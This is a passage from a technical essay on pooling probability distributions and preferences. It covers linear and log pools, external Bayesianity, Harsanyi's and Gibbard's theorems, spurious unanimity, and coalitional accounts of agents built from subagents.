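This is a linear pool of the members' updated distributions, but with new weights. The first engineer gave the alarm a probability of 0.85 and the second gave it 0.40, so their weights change from 0.5 each to 0.68 and 0.32. Averaging 0.94 and 0.5 with these weights gives 0.80.

Koliander and colleagues show that the linear pool is equivalent to averaging over rival models, with each model weighted by its probability of being correct. On that interpretation, the shift in weights is correct because the first engineer predicted the alarm better. A group can therefore keep the linear pool and stay consistent over time if it updates its weights. To do so, it needs a record of how well each member predicted past evidence, which the members' current distributions do not contain.

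The formula also explains the main result of Gordienko and colleagues, who show that the linear pool gives the same answer whether the members pool or update first, if they already agree on the probability of whatever they go on to learn. All the c_i are then equal, so the weights don't change. In the paper's example, three people all give 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions. They give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 to the claim that the country needs new immigration policies. When they learn that the first claim is true, their probabilities for the second become 0.857, 0.714 and 0.429, which average 0.667. Pooling first gives the same result, because the pooled probability that both claims are true is 0.467, and 0.467/0.7 is 0.667. The three people also agree on the probability that tax revenue is sufficient, both before and after the first update. When they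 then learn that it is insufficient, both orders give 0.75.

Gordienko and colleagues call this "fair learning" and treat it as a way around earlier impossibility results. It applies in few cases, because members who disagree about an issue usually also disagree about what evidence to expect, as the engineers did.

### From external Bayesianity to the log pool

*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) shows that, under certain regularity conditions, the log pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. The simplest way to prove such a result is to consider evidence that eliminates an outcome.

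Suppose the canteen members learn that curry is off the menu. Each member's ratio of soup to pasta stays the same, and so does the pool's ratio if the group pooled beforehand. If the group pools afterwards, the members' soup-to-pasta ratios are all it has to work with. Since both orders must give the same answer, the pool's ratio for any pair of dishes can depend only on the members' ratios for that pair. Let φ(r_1, ..., r_n) be the pool's ratio when the members' ratios are r_1 to r_n. Unanimity preservation ensures that the same φ applies to every pair. The ratio of soup to curry is the ratio of soup to pasta times the ratio of pasta to curry, both for each member and for the pool, so

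φ(r_1 s_1, ..., r_n s_n) = φ(r_1, ..., r_n) φ(s_1, ..., s_n)

Taking logarithms turns this into Cauchy's equation again, but for log ratios instead of probabilities. The well-behaved solutions are φ = Π_i r_i^(b_i), which is how the log pool combines ratios. The exponents sum to one because when all members have the same ratio, the pool must have it too.

The "well-behaved" condition is needed because log ratios, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower bound, so an assumption such as continuity is required to exclude irregular solutions. Exponents can also be negative. With exponents of 2 and −1, members whose soup-to-pasta ratios are 2 and 8 would produce a group ratio of 2²/8 = 1/2, and the group would favour pasta although both members favour soup. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) excludes negative weights for this reason.

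The argument breaks down if evidence can make outcomes improbable but never impossible. This is the setting of Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, since Genest and colleagues consider only distributions that are positive almost everywhere. More rules are then externally Bayesian. Roche describes one in which a member's weight can vary with the outcome:

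P(x) ∝ Π_i [P_i(x)/P_i(x_0)]^(b_i(x))

Here x_0 is a fixed reference outcome, and the weights b_i(x) sum to one for each x. In the canteen, with pasta as the reference, member 1 might have weight 0.75 on soup and 0.25 on curry, and member 2 the reverse. The pool is then uniform over the three dishes, whereas the ordinary log pool gave pasta probability one half. Roche's rule also preserves unanimity, so the log pool is not the only rule that satisfies both conditions in this setting. Pennock and Wellman state that it is, but they define learning as conditioning on an event, which does eliminate outcomes.

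Koliander and colleagues recover the log pool by adding the likelihood principle, under which the pool's value for an outcome before rescaling may depend only on the members' values for that outcome. Roche's rule violates this principle because its value for soup also depends on the members' values for pasta. For continuous distributions, the log pools are exactly the rules that satisfy both external Bayesianity and the likelihood principle. Genest and colleagues characterise all the externally Bayesian rules, but according to Koliander and colleagues, these rules have no simple structure in general.

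### Why only dictatorships satisfy both conditions

The formula for updating a linear pool shows why event-wise independence and external Bayesianity conflict. With three or more outcomes, event-wise independence and unanimity preservation require a linear pool with fixed weights. But updating on evidence changes those weights whenever the members gave the evidence different probabilities. If two members have positive weight, this changes the result for some distributions and evidence, as it did for the engineers. The conflict is avoided only when one member has a weight of 1, because evidence then cannot shift weight to anyone else.

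Pennock and Wellman trace the conflict to another paper that Genest published in 1984. Koliander and colleagues show that event-wise independence and external Bayesianity are enough to produce a dictatorship, even without unanimity preservation. They also consider a weaker form of external Bayesianity, in which members receive separate pieces of evidence and the group may respond as if it had received any single piece that depends on the members' evidence but not on their opinions. The log pool satisfies this weaker condition by raising each member's likelihood to the power of that member's weight. For example, if a member with weight 1/2 privately learns something that quadruples the odds of a fault, the group's odds double. The only rules that satisfy both the weaker condition and event-wise independence are dictatorships and rules that ignore all the members and always return the same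 distribution.

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, note that both conditions can serve as protection against manipulation. Suppose the engineers' manager orders a repair only if the pooled probability of a fault is at least 0.75. Under the linear pool, a chair who wants the repair can get it by holding the meeting before the alarm sounds and updating afterwards, since a meeting after the alarm would produce only 0.72. Under the log pool, the timing makes no difference, but a chair could change the result by splitting one outcome into two whose relative probabilities the members disagree on. A group choosing between the pools has to decide whether it can more easily control its timetable or its list of outcomes.

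### Preserving independence

The correlations that the linear pool introduces have an exact size. If two members both regard events A and B as independent, the gap between the linear pool's probability for both events and the product of its separate probabilities is

b_1 b_2 [P_1(A) − P_2(A)] [P_1(B) − P_2(B)]

In the earlier example from Pennock and Wellman, the gap is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0075. The gap disappears for every pair of events only if one member has all the weight. Pennock and Wellman attribute this result to several papers, including one by Lehrer and Wagner from 1983. The correlation is not necessarily a mistake, because if A occurs, the member who thought A more likely gains credibility, and that member's opinion of B should count for more.

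The log pool can fail to preserve the independence of two events only when a third event depends on both. Suppose two engineers agree that two faults occur independently, each with probability 0.5. They also agree on the probability of an alarm unless both faults are present, in which case one engineer gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. The log pool lowers the probability of cases about which its members disagree. With equal weights, the probability of both faults falls from 0.25 to 0.167. Each fault now has probability 0.444, so if the faults were independent, both would occur with probability 0.198. The pool has made the faults negatively correlated, even though the engineers disagreed only about the alarm and no one has yet heard one.

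No other rule does much better. Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that with five or more outcomes, only a dictatorship both satisfies the likelihood principle and preserves every independence on which the members agree. Pennock and Wellman found that if the rule must also preserve unanimity, it does not help to protect only the independences between events that a model names, such as the two faults and the alarm, instead of those between all combinations of these events.

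Their proof adapts an argument by Genest and Wagner that leads to Cauchy's equation. Suppose member i gives probability x_i to "no faults, alarm" and y_i to "no faults, no alarm". Whether the faults are independent depends only on the sum x_i + y_i. The pool must keep the faults independent however the members divide these sums between the two outcomes, so the total probability it gives the two outcomes can depend only on the sums. This forces the rule to be a weighted average plus a constant. Unanimity preservation makes the constant zero, which leaves the linear pool, and the formula above shows that the linear pool does not preserve independence.

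These results matter for Bayesian networks, which represent a distribution as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each event has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes, which avoids listing a probability for every combination of events. Even if all members draw the same diagram, the pool may need extra arrows. Pooling the tables one by one can also give different results depending on which way the arrows point. In another of Pennock and Wellman's examples, two members have a diagram with a single arrow from A to B, and averaging their tables gives B a probability of 0.525. If both redraw the arrow from B to A without changing their opinions, averaging gives B a probability of 0.63. Pennock and Wellman prove that any rule that works table by table and preserves unanimity must be a dictatorship. An event's table holds plain probabilities if the event comes first in the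 diagram and conditional ones if it comes last, so the rule would have to satisfy both event-wise independence and external Bayesianity.

The log pool preserves the structure of a Markov network, a diagram with undirected lines in which each event is independent of all the others given its neighbours. If the members have different diagrams, the pool needs only the lines that appear in at least one of them. A linear pool generally needs a line between every pair of events.

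### Arguments for each pool

Baccelli and Stewart think the ideal response to other people's opinions is to treat them as evidence and update on them by Bayes's rule, and they defend the log pool by comparing it with this ideal. They consider members who share a prior p and each learn that the true outcome lies in some set E_i. Member i then assigns an outcome x probability p(x)/p(E_i) if x is in E_i and zero otherwise. The weighted geometric average of these distributions is proportional to p(x) for outcomes that lie in all the sets and zero elsewhere. The log pool is therefore the prior updated on everyone's information, whatever positive weights the members have. The two detectives who together proved Alice guilty are an example. The linear pool can match the ideal only in trivial cases.

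This makes the log pool's veto, which critics usually regard as a serious defect, an advantage. But the argument requires that the members' information is never false, so that no one vetoes the truth. It also requires evidence that eliminates outcomes. Such evidence has a likelihood of 0 or 1, which stays the same when raised to the power of a weight. For evidence that only makes an outcome less likely, the log pool would give p(x) Π_i L_i(x)^(b_i), which undercounts each member's separate evidence. Multiplicative pooling handles both kinds of evidence correctly, so the argument favours the log pool over the linear pool but doesn't show that the log pool is the best rule for private information.

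The linear pool also has a Bayesian defence. In *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, Genest and Schervish (1985) consider a decision maker who wants to update on several experts' probabilities for an event but has specified only the expected values of those probabilities. If the updating formula must also satisfy a certain consistency condition, the result is a linear pool of the experts' probabilities and the decision maker's own. If the decision maker instead regards the experts as independent given whether the event occurs, the result is a product formula. The defence therefore applies best to someone who knows little about how the experts' opinions are related.

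*From Proper Scoring Rules* connects the choice of pool to how a forecaster is paid. Suppose a forecaster receives the log score of the pooled distribution and pays each member b_i times that member's own log score. With the log pool of the canteen members, the forecaster makes a profit of 0.446 whichever dish the canteen serves, and no other forecast guarantees as much. Under the quadratic score, which is 2P(x) − Σ_y P(y)² when x occurs, the linear pool has this property instead, with a guaranteed profit of 0.18. The choice between the pools then depends on how much it matters to distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001, which the log score treats as very different and the quadratic score treats as nearly the same.

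### Choosing what to give up

The table compares four rules for groups with at least three outcomes. It assumes that at least two members have positive weight in the linear and log pools.

| Property | Linear pool | Log pool | Multiplicative pool | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | yes | yes | only if the shared distribution is the prior | yes |
| Event-wise independence (and marginalisation) | yes | no | no | yes |
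| External Bayesianity | no | yes | no | yes |
| Gives one member's private evidence full weight | no | no | yes | no |
| Keeps two independent factors independent | no | yes | if the prior does | yes |
| Preserves every shared independence | no | no | no | yes |
| Treats all members alike | with equal weights | with equal weights | yes | no |

Koliander and colleagues list the fifth property for multiplicative pooling without the condition about the prior. That condition is needed because the rule divides by powers of the prior, so any correlation in the prior affects the pool. They also observe that a dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve conditions they examine, so one learns little about a rule by counting the conditions it satisfies.

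A forecasting agency that answers questions about many overlapping events has good reason to use the linear pool, because its answers won't depend on how it groups the outcomes. The linear pool isn't externally Bayesian, so the agency should adjust its members' weights as evidence comes in. The log pool is better for a network of sensors that repeatedly receive the same data, provided the designers settle the list of outcomes in advance. If the sensors collect separate data, multiplicative pooling is the natural choice, although it doesn't preserve unanimity and requires knowing the prior.

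If the members' evidence partly overlaps, weights that sum to 1 tend to make the pool too cautious, and giving each member a weight of 1 can make it overconfident. Roche recommends choosing, where possible, the weights that give the highest total log score on past cases.

The log pool's weaknesses matter less for the subagents of Lee and colleagues than for a forecasting agency, because the model's vocabulary fixes the list of outcomes. They do matter when someone asks about a class of tokens, such as all those that could begin a refusal, because the network's probability for the class can differ from the one every subagent assigns it.

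## When members have preferences: Pareto conditions and the impossibility results they lead to

Members can agree about what the group should do as well as about what is likely. The Pareto condition requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does. For single outcomes, the log pool always satisfies it. Suppose every member prefers pasta to curry, and so gives pasta a higher probability. Each member's ratio of pasta to curry is then above 1. The group's ratio is a weighted geometric average of the members' ratios, so it is above 1 too. The condition is harder to satisfy when the options are gambles, and harder still when the members disagree about the odds.

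### Harsanyi's theorem

A lottery gives each outcome a known probability, and an expected-utility maximiser ranks lotteries by the average utility of their outcomes. In 1955, John Harsanyi considered a group that ranks lotteries this way, as does each of its members. He assumed that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, and proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that this framework assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery.

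The theorem can be proved by listing the n members' expected utilities for each lottery. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides which of two lotteries to run, each member's expected utility for the combination is the average of its expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true of the group. A biased coin gives a weighted average. A function of the list that preserves all such averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

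If the group only has to be indifferent between two options whenever all members are, the weights can be zero or negative. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) notes that the weights are non-negative if the group must instead weakly prefer an option whenever all members do. They are positive if the group must also strictly prefer any option that all members weakly prefer and at least one strictly prefers. The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights, which depends on how one member's unit of utility compares with another's.

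With utilities of log P_i, this weighted sum is the exponent of the log pool. The linear pool can be derived in a similar way. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove a general version of the theorem that allows for members who cannot compare some options or who value some goods infinitely more than others. They also apply it to judgments of likelihood instead of preferences. If the group must regard two events as equally likely whenever every member does, the result is linear pooling. The same mathematics thus leads to an average of probabilities when members judge likelihood, and to an average of log-probabilities when they have preferences with these log utilities.

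Harsanyi's theorem alone does not yield the log pool, because the softmax step is an extra assumption. In the canteen, both members would prefer pasta for certain to the log pool, so a group that chooses the log pool goes against their unanimous preference between lotteries. The log pool maximises the sum of average utility and entropy. This sum is not an expected utility, because entropy is not linear in the probabilities, so the group is not one of the agents that Harsanyi's theorem describes.

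There may be good reasons to depart from Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose two members both want an indivisible object. With equal weights and equal utilities, a weighted sum gives the same value to handing it to one of them as to tossing a coin, though the coin seems fairer. The usual source for this objection is a 1967 paper by Diamond, which *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) includes in the debate about Harsanyi's theorem and distributional equity. The log pool favours the coin, but its entropy term spreads probability over outcomes regardless of who benefits, so it also gives some probability to an outcome that every member ranks last.

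### Gibbard's theorem and random dictatorship

If a group averages the utilities its members report, a member might gain by exaggerating. Gibbard (1977) studied this problem in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. In his model, each voter submits a ranking without ties, and a decision scheme turns the rankings into a lottery over the alternatives. The scheme is strategy-proof if voters can never raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, for any utilities that fit their true ranking.

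One strategy-proof scheme puts all the ballots in a hat, draws one and adopts its top choice. Another draws two alternatives from a hat and holds a majority vote between them. Tossing a coin to choose between these schemes is also strategy-proof. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme is a probability mixture of schemes, each of which either gives a single voter all the influence or allows only two fixed alternatives to win.

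Suppose we also require that y has no chance of winning if everyone ranks x above y. With three or more alternatives, this leaves only random dictatorships, in which a voter is selected at random, with fixed probabilities, and the group adopts that voter's favourite. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. The mixture cannot include a scheme limited to x and y, because one of them would have some chance of winning even if everyone preferred a third alternative to both. Each remaining scheme gives one voter all the influence. Suppose that voter ranks x above y. If everyone else did too, y would have no chance. The others' ballots make no difference, so y has no chance however they vote. The scheme therefore always selects that voter's favourite.

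*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) states the result with the weaker condition that an alternative every voter ranks first must win for certain. It also extends the result to rules that select a shortlist, from which someone later makes the final choice. If voters may have any beliefs about how likely each shortlisted alternative is to be chosen, random dictatorship is again the only possibility. If voters treat all shortlisted alternatives as equally likely to be chosen, the rule may also pick two voters at random and shortlist both their favourites. With exactly three alternatives and at least four voters, a few other rules are possible.

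The lottery behind the linear pool also draws a member at random, but it then draws an outcome from that member's distribution, where Gibbard's scheme would adopt the member's favourite. This difference matters if the members can misreport. Suppose member 1 of the canteen claims to be certain of soup. The equally weighted linear pool becomes (0.52, 0.16, 0.32), and member 1's expected utility, measured by its true log P_1, rises from −1.61 to −1.44. Member 2 has the same incentive to claim certainty about curry. If both do so, the linear pool turns into Gibbard's lottery over favourites, which is worse for both than honest reporting:

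| Lottery | Soup | Pasta | Curry | Expected utility for each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain pasta | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Log pool | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.49 |
| Linear pool | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | −1.61 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.83 |

Under random dictatorship, the members never get pasta, although both would prefer it to the lottery. Gibbard's second corollary generalises this by showing that a strategy-proof scheme must give all the power to one voter if it never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer another. The proof uses a compromise like pasta. If two voters each have a 50% chance of being selected, and each assigns utility 1 to their own favourite, 0 to the other's favourite and 0.6 to a third alternative, then random dictatorship gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 they would get from the third alternative.

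This standard of efficiency depends on the exact utilities. If both members liked pasta only slightly more than their least favourite dish, they would prefer the coin toss between soup and curry. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) therefore use weaker conditions in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*. They call a lottery inefficient only if another lottery is better for some voter and worse for none under every set of utilities that fits the rankings, and they count a false ranking as manipulation only if it helps the voter under all such utilities. With strict rankings, random dictatorship satisfies both conditions.

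When voters can be indifferent between alternatives, the standard extension of random dictatorship can produce a lottery that could be improved for some voters without making any other voter worse off. The extension draws the voters in random order and lets each in turn narrow the remaining alternatives to their favourites. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four alternatives, a to d. Voter 1 likes a and c equally and prefers both to b and d, while voter 2 has the opposite preference. Voter 3 likes a and d best, then b, then c. Voter 4 likes b and c best, then a, then d. The procedure gives a and b a probability of 7/24 each, and c and d 5/24 each. A coin toss between a and b would leave every voter with the same one-half chance of a favourite, and voters 3 and 4 would no longer risk getting their worst alternative.

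Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four voters and four alternatives, no rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike satisfies both of their conditions. They encoded the smallest case as a set of logical and arithmetical constraints, and a solver found that 94 of these, covering 47 combinations of rankings, could not all hold. A separate program then verified the proof. The theorem strengthens an earlier result in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015). It also implies a similar impossibility for rules that take utilities instead of rankings, the case that matters for the log pool.

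### Different beliefs and the duel

So far, the members have agreed on the probabilities in each lottery. When they disagree about probabilities, an option is better described as an act, which assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Each member has probabilities for the states and utilities for the outcomes, and ranks acts by expected utility.

Gilboa and colleagues imagine two gentlemen who will fight a duel unless one backs down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. Both therefore prefer to fight, and the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too.

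This agreement depends on beliefs that cannot both be right. If the first gentleman's true chance of winning is p, the duel is worth 6p − 5 to him and 1 − 6p to his opponent, which always sum to −4. The first gentleman gains only if p is above 5/6, and the second only if p is below 1/6. Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity, because the disagreement about probabilities cancels out the disagreement about outcomes.

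One might think that the Pareto condition merely gives a bad answer in this case, but it also prevents the group from being an expected-utility maximiser at all. Suppose acts can assign a lottery to each state. Acts can then be mixed just as lotteries can, and Harsanyi's argument shows that the group's expected utility is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Let "no duel" have utility zero for the group as well. For every state s and outcome x, the group's probability p and utility u must then satisfy

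p(s) u(x) = a_1 p_1(s) u_1(x) + a_2 p_2(s) u_2(x)

where a_1 and a_2 are the weights. With both weights equal to 1, the right-hand side has these values:

| State | Gentleman 1 wins | Gentleman 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 is stronger | 0.10 | −4.10 |
| Gentleman 2 is stronger | −4.10 | 0.10 |

(The theory requires a ranking even of unlikely combinations, such as the weaker man winning.) On the left-hand side, each row is the same pair of utilities multiplied by the probability of a state, so the rows must be proportional. The rows in the table are not proportional. With general weights a_1 and a_2, multiplying the entries along each diagonal and subtracting one product from the other gives −16.8 a_1 a_2. This must be zero for the rows to be proportional, so one of the weights must be zero, and the group then has the preferences of a single gentleman.

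Several theorems reach this conclusion under different assumptions. In 1979, Hylland and Zeckhauser showed that a group that derives a common probability from its members' probabilities alone, and a common utility from their utilities alone, cannot always respect unanimous preferences unless one member is a dictator. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that the rules they considered return a collective choice, not a full ranking of the options. In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showed that if two decision makers differ in both probabilities and utilities, then under mild conditions the only expected-utility preferences that respect everything the two agree on are those of one or the other.

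In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) allowed any finite number of members and used Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts. He assumed affine independence, which means that no member's utility or probability function is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant. Under weak versions of the Pareto condition, only dictatorial rules remain. The strong version, which requires the group to prefer an act if no member opposes it and at least one favours it, excludes even dictatorships, because an indifferent dictator would ignore the others' preferences. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin adds that the strong version can be satisfied only if all members have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

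These results depend on the assumption of affine independence. Suppose the only possible outcomes are that a prize goes to member 1 or to member 2, so that their utilities are exact opposites. Member 1 gives rain a probability of 0.6 and member 2 gives it 0.5. A group that wants member 1 to win and gives rain a probability of 0.7 will respect every preference the two members share, since its expected utility is twice member 1's plus member 2's, up to a constant. This group is not a dictatorship, but it is not much of a compromise either, since it wants the same outcome as member 1 and is more confident of rain than either member.

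Mongin also asks whether relaxing expected utility theory would help. In the duel table, the group values a victory by gentleman 1 at 0.10 if he is the stronger man and at −4.10 if he is the weaker. If the group's utilities can depend on the state in this way, the impossibility disappears. But preferences then no longer determine what the group believes, because doubling a state's probability and halving the utilities in it leaves the preferences unchanged. Mongin finds that adding enough structure to recover the beliefs brings back more limited impossibility results. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar result for a wide class of preferences that depart from expected utility.

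### Which agreements should count

The duel makes the Pareto condition look unreasonable, so most replies weaken it. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to acts whose outcomes are given the same probabilities by all members. If every member is indifferent between two such acts, the group must be too. This condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the gentlemen disagree about who is likely to win.

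This restricted condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probability is a linear combination of their probabilities. The utility result is Harsanyi's theorem again. For the probability result, suppose every member assigns probability 1/2 to an event. Each member is then indifferent between a bet that gives x if the event occurs and y if it doesn't, and the same bet with x and y swapped. The group must also be indifferent, so it must assign the event probability 1/2 too, unless x and y are equally good for it. Gilboa and colleagues extend the argument to all events by assuming that members can divide events as finely as they like.

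With equal weights, the group gives each gentleman a 50% chance of winning and assigns either victory a utility of −2, so the duel's expected utility for the group is −2. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason to hold the duel, not that it should be forbidden. They mention a similar example by Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option, but the experts' average probabilities and utilities favour another.

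A later proposal by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) respects a unanimous preference if there is at least one probability distribution under which every member would gain, even if no member holds it. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* places this condition between the full Pareto condition and the restricted one. The condition excludes the original duel, since no value of p is both above 5/6 and below 1/6. But it would permit the duel in an example of Dietrich's, where the second gentleman has no fear of death and his utilities are 1 for winning and 0 for losing or not fighting. If the first gentleman's chance of winning were 0.9, the duel would be worth 0.4 to him and 0.1 to his opponent, so a shared belief could justify it. Yet the two men might each be 85% sure of winning, and their agreement would then depend on a mistake just as much as in the original duel.

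Dietrich argues that the restricted condition also counts some agreements that it shouldn't. Suppose everyone thinks leaving a political union would damage the economy. Some think so because they trust the government's advisers and believe the advisers predicted damage. Others believe the advisers denied there would be damage and were wrong. They agree about the economy but for incompatible reasons, which Dietrich calls indirectly spurious unanimity. He therefore applies the Pareto condition only when the members agree about the probability of every event.

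He then adds a requirement about learning. If everyone learns the same fact, the group's new preferences must be its old ones, updated by Bayes's rule. This is external Bayesianity applied to preferences. Dietrich proves that, given continuity and more than two states, a group satisfies these conditions exactly when it combines utilities linearly and beliefs by the log pool. (In the theorem's basic form, the members' utilities are fixed. If they can change, the weights may depend on them.)

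His version of the duel has three states: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first gives these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that neither has a better weapon. With equally weighted utilities, the group values the duel as follows:

| How the group pools beliefs | Before the news | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
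|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Log pool | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A group that uses the linear pool could plan to fight if the news is good and then refuse once the good news arrives. The log pool avoids this inconsistency but violates the condition of Gilboa and colleagues. In an earlier example, two members each gave an outcome probability 0.5, and the log pool gave it 0.556. The members would be indifferent between betting on that outcome and betting against it, but the group would prefer to bet on it. Dietrich conjectures that a group can meet both the updating requirement and the restricted Pareto condition only if it takes its beliefs from a single member. If so, this would be the counterpart, for preferences, of the conflict between event-wise independence and external Bayesianity.

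Restricting the condition to shared beliefs can fail in other ways. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers members who each hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Two politicians can hold the same set and still reach a spurious agreement about a policy, because each relies on different distributions within it. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision maker whose experts all value an option at 100, but for such different reasons that she doubts their competence. She sensibly chooses a safe alternative that they all rank lower.

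The log pool of Lee and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties when one reads its members' distributions as preferences. Member i judges the pooled distribution P by the expected value of log P_i, where P_i is the member's own distribution and outcomes are drawn from P. All members use the same P, so they face a lottery with agreed probabilities, and Harsanyi's theorem applies. Spurious unanimity would again be a problem if each member instead used its own forecast of the results of the group's action.

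### Ngo's case against weighted sums

Richard Ngo, who later wrote the paper on latent subagents with Lee and Kondor, argued in March 2025 that weighted sums of utilities are a poor way to combine subagents into an agent. In his example, Alice and Bob each have utility proportional to how much cake they get. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided between them, so the smallest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

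Alice and Bob could toss a coin instead, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results. Whoever lost the toss would also have a reason to break the agreement. Ngo thinks the merged agent should be able to value fairness between its original members, which a weighted sum of their utilities doesn't allow. He also objects that a weighted sum encourages members to lie about their utilities, since their reports are usually the only evidence of them.

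Ngo proposes instead that an agent is a coalition of subagents that both cooperate and compete, and calls this coalitional agency. The subagents would bargain over procedures for making decisions, because they cannot foresee every decision they will face. They would prefer procedures in which each does best by following the rules, such as having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Ngo suggests prediction markets for combining forecasts, auctions for choosing plans and voting for settling values. He favours deciding the vote by drawing a ballot at random, as in Gibbard's scheme. If the subagents can negotiate beforehand, two of them may both switch their votes to a compromise, but this also encourages them to start from extreme positions. Ngo describes the theory as vague and tentative.

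One critic replied that the cake example misjudges what Alice wants. If her utility is proportional to the amount of cake, she would accept a one-half chance of slightly more than twice as much. A weighted-sum agent can offer such a deal by giving all the cake to whoever is easier to supply. If Alice and Bob have diminishing returns, a weighted-sum agent will divide the cake. For example, if utility is the square root of one's share, an equal division gives a total of 1.41, while giving everything to one person gives 1. Ngo accepted these points but answered that the deal depends on unrealistic conditions. Each side would overstate how hard it is to supply, and whoever got nothing would want to withdraw.

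Another critic argued that Alice and Bob should not settle for a merger if a different one would be better for both. The pairs of expected utilities they can reach, including by tossing coins, form a convex set. Every point on its upper boundary maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, so a weighted-sum agent could produce the outcome of any merger that can't be improved for both. Alice and Bob may need a coin toss to decide which such agent to become, but only where the boundary is flat, as it is in the cake example. The argument is strong if the subagents know all their options and can enforce the agreement, but Ngo doubts these conditions.

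A third objection is that agents don't need subagents. A simple chess program has a fixed way of scoring positions and a search procedure, but no parts that negotiate. Even if an agent began as a coalition, the critic expects that further optimisation would turn its members into parts of a single machine. The members might also stop bargaining and pick a leader at random. Ngo replied that this is very inefficient, as Gibbard's second corollary also implies. He accepted that coalitions and ideal utility maximisers would behave alike in the limit of perfect planning, but thinks realistic agents, including many superhuman ones, will fall well short of that limit.

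The log pool addresses part of Ngo's complaint, even though it starts from a weighted sum. Suppose Alice gives "Alice gets the cake" a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. With equal weights, the log pool gives each of them an even chance of getting the cake. If Alice's weight rises to 0.51, her chance rises only to 0.511, whereas an agent that maximised the weighted sum would always give her the cake. The softmax step makes the result change gradually with the weights and gives the agent a reason to randomise.

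It doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. If member 1 of the canteen doubles its reported utilities, the log pool becomes about (0.38, 0.53, 0.09). Member 1's expected utility rises from −1.49 to −1.07, and member 2's falls to −1.85. If both members double their reports, the pool is (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and each gets −1.37. This is better for both than if they had both reported honestly, because their combined exaggerations favour pasta. Alice and Bob have no such compromise, so doubling both their reports would leave the odds even. A subagent in a neural network would have this incentive only if something rewarded it for its own utility. Ordinary training rewards the whole network's output, so it gives a component no separate reason to exaggerate.

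## What it means for a member to gain from pooling

Whether a member benefits from a group depends on what it would have had without one. Lee and colleagues compare two lotteries over the same outcomes. In the first, the member's own distribution P_i decides what happens, and in the second the pool P does. The member values each lottery by the expected value of log P_i, and the difference is its welfare gap:

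Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i]

E_P is the average when outcomes follow P. Strict unanimous benefit means that Δ_i is above zero for every member.

The original canteen members both lose from the log pool. Each has an expected utility of −0.78 under its own distribution and −1.49 under the pool, so each has a gap of −0.71. Members with more similar tastes can do better. Suppose Ann and Ben both strongly prefer pasta, but Ann's second choice is soup and Ben's is curry:

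| | Soup | Pasta | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Log pool, equal weights | 0.031 | 0.938 | 0.031 |

Ann's expected utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318. Her gap is therefore 0.040, and Ben's is the same.

### Other ways to write the gap

Writing out both averages as sums gives

Δ_i = Σ_x [P(x) − P_i(x)] log P_i(x)

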